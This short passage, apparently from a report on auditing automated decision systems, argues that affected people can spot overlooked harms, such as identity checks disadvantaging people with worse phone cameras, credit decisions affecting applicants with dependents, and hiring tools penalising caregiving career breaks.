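Besides giving ratings, affected people may point out disadvantages that lawyers and auditors have missed. In the workshops on identity checks, participants said that people with less money could be further disadvantaged because they may have worse phone cameras. In the credit study, 12 people were concerned about applicants with dependents. A hiring tool might cause a similar problem if it penalizes career breaks taken to care for relatives. Auditors can investigate these concerns with data, without asking anyone to choose a number between 0 and 1.
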